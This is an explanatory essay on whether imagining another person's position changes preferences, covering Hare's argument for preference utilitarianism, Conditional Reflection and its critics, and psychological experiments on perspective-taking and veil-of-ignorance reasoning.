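# Preference change in moral deliberation and the aggregation of preferences

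## What are preferences, and why do methods of adding them up hold them fixed?

In moral deliberation, someone deciding how to treat other people often imagines being in their position, and this may change what she wants. Elections, surveys and utilitarian calculations combine what people want into one verdict, and usually treat those wants as already settled. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether imagining another person's position really produces new preferences, whether the result supports utilitarianism, and which preferences should count when they change.

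### Preferences, profiles and aggregation

A preference is a person's favouring one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is an evaluation, so it concerns what is worth having or doing, whereas a belief concerns what is the case. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so "Ann prefers trains to planes" can be true whether or not trains are better. It is comparative, so Ann's liking for trains is not a preference unless she favours them over something else, such as planes.

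Every preference has a direction, and most arguments about moral deliberation also require it to have a strength. Economists have been wary of strength. Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, built formal tools that reintroduced strength, measured on an interval scale. On such a scale, as with Celsius temperature, the differences between values are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. These tools compare the strengths of one person's preferences, but they do not establish whether one person's preference is stronger than another's.

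There is also a dispute about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind, and they point out that people prefer one lottery prize to another even though they can't choose which one they win. The dispute matters for moral imagination. A preference about how others should treat me if I were you could show up only in what I say, if at all, because nobody ever chooses whether to be someone else. Anyone who believes in such preferences has reason to side with the mentalists.

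An aggregation method is any rule that turns a list of preferences, called a preference profile, into one ranking or verdict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, three people rank three alternatives. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. If they vote on the alternatives two at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so majority voting produces no winner. If the third person then changes their mind and moves A ahead of C, A beats both B and C, and the same rule produces a winner.

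### The teacher and the two students

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, uses a simple example. A teacher has agreed to meet two of his students, John and Mary, at his department, at no fixed time. The secretary phones him at home to say that the students have arrived and are waiting. The weather is beautiful, and he would much rather cycle than drive. The students dislike waiting and want him there as soon as possible.

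Rabinowicz gives the teacher's preference for cycling a strength of 4, and the students' opposing preferences strengths of 3 and 2. A plus sign marks a preference for cycling and a minus sign a preference against it, so the profile is (+4, -3, -2).

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by strength. Here the sum is 4 - 3 - 2 = -1, which is negative, so the teacher ought to drive. Neither student's preference alone outweighs the teacher's. If only John were waiting, the sum would be +1 and the teacher ought to cycle. A show of hands also favours driving, by two to one, but the two methods can give different results. If the teacher's preference were +6, the sum would favour cycling, while a show of hands would still favour driving.

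Few philosophers think that satisfying every kind of preference makes a person's life go better. Some preferences rest on mistakes and some are malicious, and the usual remedy is to exclude or correct them before counting. The cycling case avoids this problem because wanting a ride in the sun, or not wanting to sit in a corridor, is neither mistaken nor malicious.

### Three senses of "fixed"

An aggregation rule is a mathematical function that assigns a verdict to each profile of preferences, so it needs a profile before it can give a verdict. The figure of -1 is the sum of the list (+4, -3, -2), not a fixed fact about the teacher and his students. If the teacher's +4 shrinks halfway through the morning, somebody has to decide which list to use, because the rule for adding doesn't specify one.

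Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem set the agenda for modern social choice theory, stated the assumption openly in *Social Choice and Individual Values*. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he took individual values as given, "not capable of being altered by the nature of the decision process itself". He called this the standard view in economics, but acknowledged that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had thought it unrealistic. He also saw that if the method of choosing can alter people's values, it becomes much harder to say what makes one method preferable to another. Suppose a town can settle a question by an immediate ballot or after a week of public meetings, and the meetings change minds. Each method might perfectly satisfy the preferences people hold when it ends, which would leave no neutral set of preferences for comparing the two.

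Besides what Arrow assumed, "fixed" can mean fixed over time, so that what the teacher wants on Monday he still wants on Friday. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a strong version of this in 1977, arguing that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices and income, can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result. The same entry gives several reasons for thinking that preferences do change: behaviour shifts with hormones and blood sugar, most adults can remember wanting different things as children, and self-restraint would make little sense if a person's motives could never change. Still, adding up preferences for a single decision doesn't require them to be fixed over time, because a decision made on Friday can use the preferences people have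 on Friday.

Arrow needed preferences to stay fixed during the deliberation itself, which is a different requirement. The teacher might have wanted to cycle on every fine morning for ten years and still lose the wish in the five minutes he spends picturing John in the corridor. If the later figure is the one that ought to count, a calculation that used the +4 from the start of those five minutes would be wrong, however steady his preference had been until then.

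A person's preferences can also depend on which option she ends up with. Someone deciding whether to have children may expect to be glad of either outcome once she is living with it. Even if her preferences stayed the same while she deliberated and in the years before, anyone adding up people's preferences would still have to choose between what she wants now and what she would want in each of the two futures.

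An analyst can still reasonably hold a profile of preferences fixed during a calculation without believing that anyone's preferences are permanent, much as a census counts the population on one night. But this gives the analyst no reason to choose the profile from one moment over the profile from another.

### Four things called preference change

People use "preference change" just as loosely. It can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

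The teacher may gain a new preference about a hypothetical case. He imagines being John, with John's impatience as well as John's seat in the corridor, and prefers that the teacher drive in that case. He keeps his +4 for the actual morning, so he has added a preference without giving any up. The argument Rabinowicz examines begins with this additive kind of preference change.

Preference revision means replacing an existing preference. Here the teacher starts at +4 and ends up mildly against the same ride. Rabinowicz introduces revision only later, to repair the argument. It is the more demanding idea, because the person has to give up a preference. Revision can also leave part of the new ranking unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper who ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C and then comes to like C better than A. Her new preference does not settle where B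 belongs, since the orders C, A, B and C, B, A both fit it.

People also acquire new tastes by living differently, with little or no reasoning. Economists have modelled habit, social imitation and parental influence, and the philosopher L. A. Paul has written about the sudden, radical changes that adults can undergo. If the teacher moves house and cycles to work every day for a year, he may become devoted to cycling without ever considering anyone else's position.

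People also give inconsistent answers to the same question when it is put in different ways. At breakfast, the teacher says yes when asked whether he would like to cycle, and no when asked whether he would like to keep two students waiting, though both questions concern the same trip. It is hard to tell whether anything has changed. He may have a settled preference that one of the questions measured badly, or he may have had no preference until somebody asked. Robert Nozick's view of decisions is closer to the second reading, because he held that reasons get their weights when we decide, rather than having weights that we discover.

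Learning a fact differs from all four when it changes only a person's means. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well stop buying it if she no longer believes this, but she will still want healthy teeth. The teacher who hears a storm warning will take the car, though he still likes riding in the sun. A rough test is whether the person would have wanted the same thing earlier, had she known what she knows now. The test is rough because news can sometimes change a person's ends too. A bereavement may leave someone with no desire for company, although it has taught her nothing new about company.

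The test is harder to apply when someone imagines another person's position. By picturing John's wait, the teacher may simply learn how tedious that corridor is. If he already cared about his students' comfort, he has learned a fact and his ends haven't changed. If he didn't care about it before and now does, his ends have changed. He decides to drive in both cases, so we could not tell them apart from an experiment that recorded only his choice.

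### Hare's project

Richard Hare (1919–2002), a moral philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, tried to show by reasoning alone that imagining oneself in other people's positions leads to the utilitarian sum of preferences. His argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) begins with the meaning of moral words. For Hare, a moral judgement is a prescription, so sincerely agreeing that someone ought to do something means wanting them to do it, strongly enough to override one's other wants. Sincerely agreeing with a plain statement of fact involves no such desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* discusses the obvious objection that people often admit they ought to do something and then fail even to try. Hare first replied that such people may be psychologically unable to act, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later accepted that different things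 go wrong in different cases.

Hare also holds that moral judgements are universalizable, meaning that a judgement about one situation must apply equally to any situation that differs only in who occupies which role. A universal judgement can still be narrow. For example, "Always give true evidence on oath" covers few occasions, but it is universal because it mentions nobody by name.

In an example from Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963), A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B merely decides to imprison A, there may be no argument against his decision, but if he claims that he *ought* to, he relies on a principle under which C ought to imprison him too. Hare thought the argument would still work if B had no debts, because the principle would also cover the hypothetical case in which B was in A's position.

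That hypothetical case is a role-reversed situation, which is like the actual one except that I have another person's role, desires and character. So a teacher who says that he ought to cycle also prescribes the ride for the case in which he is John and the case in which he is Mary.

So far this only rules out special pleading. In the 1963 version, someone Hare called a "fanatic" could still get round the argument, because he might be so attached to the ideal that debtors deserve a hard time that he would accept prison for himself. The later argument is meant to prevent this by treating everything to be weighed as a preference. Hare, as quoted by Rabinowicz, describes prescriptions, including moral ones, as "expressions of preferences or of desires in a wide sense". An ideal is then one more preference, and its weight depends on how many people hold it and how strongly. *Richard M. Hare*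 (Baron, 2023) describes the thinker as combining the effects on everyone's preferences as if these were conflicting preferences of her own. Hare believed that anyone who did this with full information and enough imagination would reach the preference-utilitarian verdict, which for the teacher means the car.

Rabinowicz is not sure that prescribing and preferring are the same thing. Philosophers such as Michael Bratman distinguish desires from intentions, and accepting a prescription might likewise be a different state of mind from having a preference. Hare himself also allowed a way out, which is not to moralise at all. The teacher does not violate Hare's logic if he gets on his bicycle and makes no claim about what he ought to do.

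Hare largely takes for granted that the strengths of different people's preferences are comparable. Rabinowicz calls that assumption highly contentious and adopts it for the sake of the argument. If each person's preferences were instead measured on a private scale with its own units, we could double the teacher's number without changing anything about the three people. The sum would then be 8 - 3 - 2 = +3, and he ought to cycle. It also isn't obvious that a common scale always exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hare gives the example of one person who feels like doing something but, for no compelling reason, doesn't do it, and another who does it without having felt any wish to. There may be no answer as to which of them had the stronger preference.

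Even on a common scale, Hare's argument requires the teacher to form his own preference of -3 about the case in which he is John, whereas the plain sum simply uses John's -3. The teacher is supposed to form this preference just by fully knowing what he would want if he were John.

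## If I know what I would want in your place, must I want it now for that case?

Hare answered yes, and his argument for utilitarianism depends on that answer. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who reconstructed the argument in 1988, called this step Conditional Reflection. As Rabinowicz states the principle, someone who fully knows what she would want in an imagined case must already have a preference about that case with the same sign (for or against) and the same strength.

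### What the teacher gains

The teacher starts with a single preference, his +4 for cycling this morning. He then considers the case in which he is John, with John's temperament and dislike of waiting, and sees that he would oppose the ride with strength 3. If Conditional Reflection holds, he now has, as himself, a preference of -3 about that case. Thinking about Mary's position gives him another preference, of -2.

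| Case | His preference before imagining | His preference after imagining |
|---|---|---|
| The actual morning | +4 | +4 |
| He is John | none | -3 |
| He is Mary | none | -2 |

The numbers match the profile that a utilitarian would add up, but in that profile they belonged to three people, and here they all belong to the teacher. He has not revised any of his preferences, and the two he has added concern cases that will never arise.

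What he would want as John is a hypothetical preference, which he predicts but does not have. It is easy to confuse with a conditional preference, which is what he now wants for the case where he is John. *Logic, Facts and Representation* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 1993), a book-length study of Hare, illustrates the difference with someone who dislikes opera and considers a person who longs to hear Verdi's *Rigoletto*. He still dislikes opera, but if Hare is right, he now wants *Rigoletto* played in the case where he is that person, as strongly as that person wants it.

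### Knowing what suffering is like

Hare's defence of the principle starts from pain. I can say "I shall want not to be whipped" without thinking much about the whipping. Hare held that I am really thinking about what it would be like only if I now want not to be whipped in that situation. He argued that if I fully represent another person's suffering, I acquire an aversion to undergoing it that is as strong as theirs. He extended the claim to preferences of every kind, including a mild dislike of corridors.

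He did not think imagination tells us what other people feel, and he called it a common source of error. The teacher has to learn what John wants from what John says and does, and from his own feelings when someone was late. The preference follows only once the teacher has this knowledge and brings it properly to mind.

The example is persuasive partly because few people can picture agony vividly without recoiling from it. It is much easier to picture somebody's longing for *Rigoletto* and feel no desire at all, and Hare has to insist that such a picture is incomplete.

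The strength of a preference about being someone else is also hard to explain. In an earlier essay, which Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes, Hare explained intensity through action, saying that the more intense of two conflicting desires is the one the person acts on. The teacher can act on his wish to cycle but never on his preference about being John. Only the weight this preference carries in his final judgement could show that its strength is 3 rather than 1, but the strength was meant to explain that weight.

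### The prescriptive "I"

Hare also tried to explain why the principle should be true by virtue of meaning. He suggested that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. In ordinary use it picks out a person by such things as a brain, memories and a personality, but it also expresses concern for that person. If I think of the man on his way to the dentist as myself, I thereby already want him not to suffer. So when the teacher thinks "if I were John", the teacher thereby prefers, other things being equal, that John's wants be satisfied in that case.

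This lets Hare keep his view that no prescription follows from facts alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Napoleon to illustrate the danger. He very much wanted to win at Waterloo, but it would be odd if that fact alone committed me to wanting a French victory in the case where I am Napoleon. Hare can reply that "if I were Napoleon" is not a purely factual supposition, because the "I" already contains a prescription.

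Some philosophers have doubted that I can suppose myself in your place. C. C. W. Taylor argued in 1965 that nothing would count as Smith's being Napoleon, so there is nothing for Smith to imagine. Hare replied that names and pronouns differ. The name "Jones" implies some of Jones's properties, so "if Jones were exactly like Smith" may contradict itself. The word "I" implies so few properties that everyone would understand a notice on a stove reading "I am hot". Hare even allowed that I can consider being a stove or a mountain, although there is no point in doing so because as either one I could not care what happened to me.

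The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the prescriptive "I" makes Taylor's doubt worse. If my being Napoleon were an ordinary possibility, logic could hardly dictate my attitude towards it, since people can take any attitude, however foolish, towards an ordinary possibility. A case that comes with an attitude built in may not be a separate situation, and Zeno Vendler thought it was only the same situation seen from another perspective.

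It is also unclear how much concern the "I" is meant to express. If it made me adopt Napoleon's wishes outright, I could never prescribe his defeat for the case in which I am Napoleon, so I could never accept a universal principle under which men like him lose. One determined person could then veto any principle. Hare therefore needs a weaker requirement, that I weigh Napoleon's preferences in proportion to their strength and treat everyone else's the same way. The encyclopedia asks how he can prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" leads to exactly this. Hare wrote that calling someone "I" expresses "at least a considerably greater concern" for that person's preferences than for a stranger's, but that does not settle whether the teacher's preference about being John should be -3 or -1.

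Rønnow-Rasmussen finds a conflict with Hare's own account of prescribing, which is telling someone to make something the case. Someone who says "I ought to pay my taxes" does this, but someone who says "If I ought to pay my taxes, I will pay them" does not. Hare had conceded a similar point about "good" in a dispute with the philosopher John Searle. The teacher's thought, "If I were John, I would prefer that the teacher drive," is also hypothetical. The teacher tells nobody to do anything merely by having it, so it is hard to see how having it could amount to prescribing.

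Suppose, even so, that "I" does have a descriptive and a prescriptive element. Ingmar Persson, whom Rønnow-Rasmussen credits with the objection, asked what prevents us from separating them. Hare himself had argued that speakers can always start using an evaluative word purely descriptively. With a purely descriptive "I", the teacher could know everything about what being John would be like and want nothing in particular for that case. Unless Hare can show that "I" can't be used this way, he has only described how people happen to use a pronoun, and someone who doesn't share the concern could use it differently.

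### Gibbard's reconstruction

Gibbard's version of the argument makes it easier to see why Hare needs Conditional Reflection. Without this principle, a teacher who thinks that students ought to wait for their professors could sincerely prescribe the ride in all three cases without discomfort. Conditional Reflection requires him to have preferences of -3 and -2 about the ride in two of those cases. He must then form what Gibbard calls his preference "all told" from three preferences about three different cases, which is a separate problem.

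Several critics overlooked the principle and took Hare to be deriving utilitarianism from the meaning of moral words alone. Hare preferred Gibbard's reading, commenting that Gibbard, "unlike many writers, gets me right" (quoted in Daskal 2019, *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*).

In an objection by Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, Socrates has decided to drink the hemlock because he believes it is the only virtuous option. His friends want him not to. He can see that in their place he would want what they want, yet remain unmoved, because he thinks he would then have lost sight of the virtue of the act. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that Pettit and Smith have left out Conditional Reflection. If the principle is true, Socrates can't work out what he would want as one of his friends and then decide whether to care, because knowing it already gives him a preference about that case. Hare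 also rules out appeals to moral convictions, such as a belief about which option is virtuous, at this stage of the reasoning.

This is right as an account of Hare, but it doesn't settle whether Socrates' state of mind is possible. He seems to understand his friends perfectly well and yet discount what he would want in their place, which Conditional Reflection rules out.

Gibbard raised a problem about external preferences, which concern something other than the person's own experiences, such as a dying man's wish about where he is buried. He argued that if such preferences count, two fully rational people may still disagree, which Hare had denied. Hare could exclude external preferences as irrational, but he would then lose his answer to the fanatic, whose ideal is a preference of this kind, and have a weaker case for keeping promises to the dying. Hare set external preferences aside for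 the time being, and Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks he did so because counting them had awkward results, rather than because he doubted that the principle covered them.

The cycling example avoids this difficulty because John and Mary object to their own waiting. If Mary instead disapproved of bicycles on principle, the teacher would have to decide whether imagining himself as Mary gives him her disapproval as well as her boredom.

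### Preferences I would not endorse

Rabinowicz tests the principle on a hypothetical sadist. If I had a sadistic disposition, I would want to cause pain. But knowing this doesn't make me want now to cause pain in that case. Most people would instead hope that somebody stopped them.

Hare counted only preferences that would survive exposure to logic and the facts, a test he took from Richard Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy". The sadist's desire may pass this test, because a sadist may know exactly what he is doing and reason without error. Hare accepted that bizarre preferences which pass should count equally, because they matter to the people who have them. The victims' preferences might outweigh the sadist's in the final sum, which would save the verdict. But Conditional Reflection would still be false if I know what I would want as a sadist and fail to acquire that preference.

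Ill-informed preferences raise a different problem. Peter Sandøe, in an example that Rønnow-Rasmussen discusses, describes a person who refuses to give blood for fear of getting AIDS. If he knew the conditions under which people give blood in Denmark, he would stop refusing for that reason, but he will never take in the facts. If I were that person, I would refuse. The principle as stated therefore gives me a preference as strong as his for refusing in that case, although I know his fear is groundless. If Hare corrects the preference before I reflect it, I acquire one that the man doesn't have and never will. Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to agree with Sandøe that in at least some cases it would be wrong to disregard the actual preference.

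Every exception weakens Hare's argument. He used the example of suffering to argue that I can't fully know a preference without coming to have it myself for the hypothetical case. If I can fully know what the sadist wants and not share it, then knowledge alone doesn't produce the preference in less objectionable cases either. Something else must contribute, such as my approval of the preference or my trust in the person I would be. Rabinowicz points out that the objection doesn't affect the cycling example, because the students' preferences are perfectly reasonable. That is true, but the argument then needs a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and Hare had hoped to rely only on facts and logic.

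### A truth about concepts, or a demand of rationality?

Hare took Conditional Reflection to be a conceptual truth. On that reading, someone who lacks the sadist's preference for the case in which he is a sadist can't fully know what being one is like. No counterexample is possible, since the missing preference would prove that the knowledge was incomplete. Hare limited the claim to the sense of "know" that moral thinking demands, which protects it further but makes it less interesting. A teacher who knows all about John in the ordinary sense could reasonably ask why he needs this special knowledge before deciding how to get to work.

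Rabinowicz suggests that the principle may instead be a requirement of rationality, one that ideally self-integrated and self-confident people meet. A teacher can then know what John wants and lack the matching preference, but such a teacher falls short of an ideal. This reading fits the sadist's case better, because I can be well integrated and still have no confidence in the person I would be if I enjoyed cruelty.

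It also weakens the proof. Hare wanted anyone who understood the moral words and knew the facts to reach the same verdict. If Conditional Reflection is a further demand of rationality, someone can understand the words and know the facts but decline to meet it, and we need to give him a reason to meet it. Experiments on whether people actually acquire such preferences would not provide that reason, because a demand of rationality can be sound even if most people fail to meet it.

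### Daskal's restricted argument

Daskal, a philosopher at Northern Illinois University, saves part of the argument by changing what a person has to reflect. Hare applied Conditional Reflection to both preferences and prescriptions because he took prescriptions to express preferences, but Daskal treats the two separately. Someone can stand back from what she would prescribe in another person's position and ask whether it would be well founded. Daskal calls this critical distance. Hare thought people could not take it towards their preferences, and Daskal is unsure whether they can.

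Critical distance is a problem for Hare because, if I can stand back from what I would prescribe as somebody else, merely knowing what I would prescribe doesn't commit me to prescribing it now. Daskal therefore has people reflect "evaluatively informed prescription tendencies", which are roughly what a person would be inclined to prescribe if she were not mistaken about what matters.

The change makes a difference when people undervalue themselves. Suppose Mary has grown up believing that her time is worth nothing compared with a professor's, so she doesn't mind waiting and her preference is 0 instead of -2. Under Hare's principle, the teacher then acquires no preference against the ride for the case where he is Mary, and the plain sum becomes 4 - 3 + 0 = +1, in favour of cycling. On Daskal's version, if conditioning has kept Mary from recognising her own worth, the teacher may have to reflect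 a prescription that gives her interests more weight than she does. The same applies to adaptive preferences, which people form by lowering their wants to fit poor circumstances.

Daskal also uses "prescribe" in a sense weak enough for all sides to accept. He therefore doesn't need to rely on one of Hare's least popular claims, that nobody sincerely makes a moral judgement without a corresponding overriding desire.

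Daskal acknowledges that the restriction leaves the argument too weak to establish utilitarianism on its own. The argument still limits which moral judgements a person can make, and it can support a larger one. He has in mind the work of Gibbard and the economist John Harsanyi, who ask what people would agree to in fair conditions. Someone who dislikes the result may object that she never agreed to anything, and the reply is "You'd have agreed". If Daskal is right, that reply has force, because a person can't simply dismiss what she would have prescribed in a hypothetical case.

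His version requires a view about values at the outset, because the teacher cannot decide that Mary undervalues her time without already having some idea of what it is worth. Hare wanted to derive moral conclusions from the argument, but this version has to assume some of them.

### The parallel with belief

A similar principle about belief has a stronger defence. According to Rabinowicz, Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires a person who knows what she would believe in a hypothetical situation to have an equally strong belief now, conditional on that situation. Van Fraassen showed in 1984 that anyone who violates this principle is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens.

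Suppose Ann knows that she will think rain 80 per cent likely if tonight's weather forecast is bad, but she now thinks rain only 50 per cent likely given a bad forecast. A bookmaker pays her 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, with the deal cancelled if the forecast is good. If the forecast is bad, he sells her an identical ticket for 80p, which by then she considers a fair price. The payouts cancel out, and she has lost 30p whether or not it rains.

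If the forecast is good, Ann has lost nothing so far, so the bookmaker adds a bet on the forecast. She thinks a good forecast and a bad one equally likely, so she accepts a bet that pays her 15p if it is bad and loses her 15p if it is good. She then ends up 15p down in either case. She accepts this bet only because she gives a bad forecast some chance. If she gave it none, she would not risk losing 15p on a good forecast, whatever the prize for a bad one, and the bookmaker could not guarantee himself a profit.

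Even for beliefs, a sure loss doesn't always show that the present attitude is at fault. Ann may know that after six drinks she would be certain she could drive home safely. She still shouldn't believe now that she could drive safely after six drinks, even though a bookmaker who met her in the bar could exploit the difference between her sober and drunken beliefs. Her drunken belief is at fault, much as the sadist's desire is in Rabinowicz's example.

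Rabinowicz suggested in 1989 that a similar betting argument might support a reflection principle for preferences. It might do so for situations that could really arise. The teacher may have to wait in a corridor himself one day, and someone could perhaps profit from a mismatch between what he wants now for that day and what he knows he will want when it comes. But the probability that he will occupy exactly John's position this morning, with John's body, character and desires, is zero. He will therefore never lose a bet by knowing what John wants and not wanting it for the case in which he is John, so if that indifference is irrational, it must be for a reason other than the risk of losing bets.

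## What happens to people's preferences when they imagine being someone else?

Psychologists can ask people to imagine being someone else and record what they then say, choose or give away. A direct test of Conditional Reflection would measure how strongly John objects to the ride and how strongly the teacher, after imagining being John, objects to it for the case in which he himself is John. Most experiments instead record responses such as how a participant divides a benefit or judges a dilemma after the exercise. These correspond to the teacher's final choice of the car, which he might make out of pity or good manners without having acquired John's preference.

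### My feelings in your place, or yours

Putting yourself in someone's shoes can mean keeping your own tastes and picturing yourself in their circumstances, or trying to picture how they feel, given their tastes. *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Cherry Pie Problem. You love cherry pie, and you are planning a party for someone who loathes it and would rather have chocolate cake. If you ask what you would want at your own party, you will serve the wrong dessert. You can correct this by imagining that you share their tastes, but Schwitzgebel thinks that is a needlessly complicated way to follow the rule of giving people the dessert they prefer.

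Hare's role-reversed situation includes the other person's desires, so his argument requires me to imagine how you feel. Batson and colleagues tested whether this has different effects from imagining how I would feel in your situation. They played students a recording that they passed off as a pilot radio interview with a young woman in serious need. They told a third of the students to stay objective, a third to imagine how the woman felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation. Both kinds of imagining produced empathy. Students who imagined themselves in her situation also felt personal distress, which earlier research had linked to self-interested motives. A distressed listener could get relief by helping the woman, but also by switching off the radio.

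Neither instruction produces everything Hare's argument requires. The students who pictured themselves in the woman's situation were upset on their own account, which resembles the aversion he thought we acquire when we fully represent suffering. But they may have relied on their own tastes instead of the woman's. The students who pictured her feelings focused on the right person, but they could still think of her as somebody else. In any case, the experiment measured emotions, and a student can feel sorry for someone without forming a preference about a case in which the student is that person.

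*As you would have them do unto you* (Batson, Lishner and colleagues, 2003) examined how imagining another person's situation affects what people do. In the first experiment, participants each assigned two tasks, one clearly more desirable, between themselves and another person. Imagining themselves in the other person's place did little to make their decisions fairer. Imagining the other person's feelings made them more likely to give that person the better task outright, apparently because it increased their empathy.

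If both people want the better task with a strength of 3, the utilitarian sum is the same whoever gets it. A participant who had taken on the other's preference at full strength would therefore be indifferent, and might toss a coin. So when empathy leads people to give the better task to the other person, it seems to do something other than copy that person's preference at its original strength.

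In the second experiment, participants were given an unequal assignment, with a large benefit for them and nothing for the other person. They could accept it or change it so that both received a moderate benefit. This time, imagining themselves in the other's place did make them significantly more likely to share. Participants may have learned more from the exercise in this case. When both people stand to gain or lose the better task, a participant already knows from her own position most of what she would learn by imagining the other's. When she is about to get a lot, it is easier to overlook what it is like to get nothing. Sharing may also have produced a larger total benefit. If the large benefit is worth 4 and each moderate one is worth 3, sharing yields 6 instead of 4.

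Both experiments recorded allocations, which don't show whether participants' preferences changed. The exercise may have changed what they wanted for themselves and the other person, which would be preference revision, or it may have reminded them that they already cared about fairness. Batson later grew less hopeful about the method. In *Moral masquerades* (2008), he reported considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy, which he defines as wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral, and wrote that the effects of imagining oneself in another's place "appear limited". Someone who wants to look fair may divide things more evenly after such an exercise without any change in her other preferences.

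People may also come to care about others without imagining being them. Schwitzgebel finds this view in Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, who tells of a despotic king who spared an ox on its way to slaughter because he could not bear its frightened look. The king did not ask what he would want if he were the ox. Mengzi advised him to extend the same kindness to his subjects, whom he had been treating brutally. If concern can start and spread this way, asking people to picture another person's feelings may work by arousing concern directly. The teacher who pictures John fidgeting in the corridor may come to want him to be comfortable without ever forming a preference about being John.

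### Imagining someone I disagree with

The students in the corridor want something that nobody would object to. People find it harder to enter into a view they reject, and in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) found that trying to do so can backfire. An established method of persuasion is to have people think up arguments for the side they oppose, which often makes them more open to it. In three experiments with 2,734 participants, the researchers had some people take the perspective of someone on the other side. These people became less receptive to the opposing view, and their attitudes changed less. The researchers had preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans before they collected the data.

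Catapano and her colleagues explain the result by the values that the arguments appeal to. Someone who opposes a new tax might be moved by an argument for it that appeals to her own values, such as thrift. If she thinks as a supporter would, she is more likely to produce arguments that appeal to the supporter's values, which don't move her. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* quotes Catapano as saying that self-persuasion can move people from entrenched views, but that perspective-taking "can actually undermine its effectiveness".

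These experiments measured whether people revised their preferences, so they don't refute Conditional Reflection. An opponent of the tax could want it passed in the case where she is one of its supporters and still oppose it as herself. The participants resemble Pettit and Smith's Socrates, who could see what he would want as one of his friends without changing what he wanted. The experiments do count against the more casual hope that imagining other people's standpoints will by itself move our actual preferences towards theirs.

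Sean Laurent's doctoral dissertation at the University of Oregon came closer to the problem of the sadist. He asked participants to take the perspective of a person with racist attitudes, then measured their own attitudes. Under many circumstances, participants seemed to refuse the person's views. But in a study of 101 people, taking the person's perspective and also being told how the person had come to hold those views led participants to score higher on explicit racism. The effect was mediated by what Laurent calls self-target merging, a blurring of the line between oneself and the other person, rather than by liking the person more.

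This result may give Hare some support. He held that anyone who does not share a preference for the imagined case has not fully represented it, and here people took on more of the attitude once they knew more about the person. However, his argument requires them to acquire the attitude only for the case in which they are that person. Laurent's participants scored higher when answering as themselves, which is a revision of their own attitudes and hardly a change that a moral argument should aim for. This is also only one fairly small study, and it does not show whether the attitudes lasted beyond the session.

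### An equal chance of being anyone

Some experiments ask people directly what they would prefer in another position. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* studies accidents in which a self-driving car must endanger either its passengers or pedestrians. Participants considered the accident as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and this perspective strongly determined what they wanted the car to do. A person who says what she would want as the pedestrian is reporting a preference about a hypothetical case, so this is the additive kind of change that Hare's argument begins with. But she imagines being there with her own character, and her answer can't be compared with that of an actual pedestrian whose desires she was meant to take on.

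The political philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971 that people should choose the principles of a just society as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they are rich or poor, healthy or ill. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned this into an exercise for particular dilemmas and tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. A follow-up, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the method with a well-known case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Participants imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want from pure self-interest. They would have a five in six chance of living if the push happened and a one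 in six chance if it didn't. They then judged the ordinary version of the case and approved of pushing more often than people who had not done the exercise.

The effect also appeared in decisions about real money. As Huang explained in an interview for Marketplace's *Want to be fair* (2020), participants could direct a $200 donation to an American or an Indian charity that treats blindness. Before choosing, some imagined that they had a one in three chance of being an American who would benefit and a two in three chance of being an Indian who would. They were more likely than the others to choose the Indian charity, where the money would help more people.

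Imagining several positions, thinking about probabilities and working with numbers might each have changed people's answers, even without an equal chance of being each person. To separate these influences, Huang and colleagues used a dilemma in which a self-driving car could save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall and killing its passenger. One group imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger and a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, which gave them an equal chance of being any of the ten people. A comparison group imagined the reverse odds, so they did much the same reasoning without giving each person equal weight. Among the 735 participants, those in the first group later judged it more acceptable for cars to minimise deaths.

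The reversed odds may have pushed the comparison group towards protecting the passenger, so this experiment can't show how far each group moved. From the whole series, though, Huang and colleagues conclude that neither anchoring on the first answer nor perspective-taking in general can explain their results. If they are right, the experiments are harder to use as support for Conditional Reflection, because that principle concerns what I gain from fully imagining one person's position, while the experiments point to the equal weighting of positions, which belongs to a later stage of Hare's argument.

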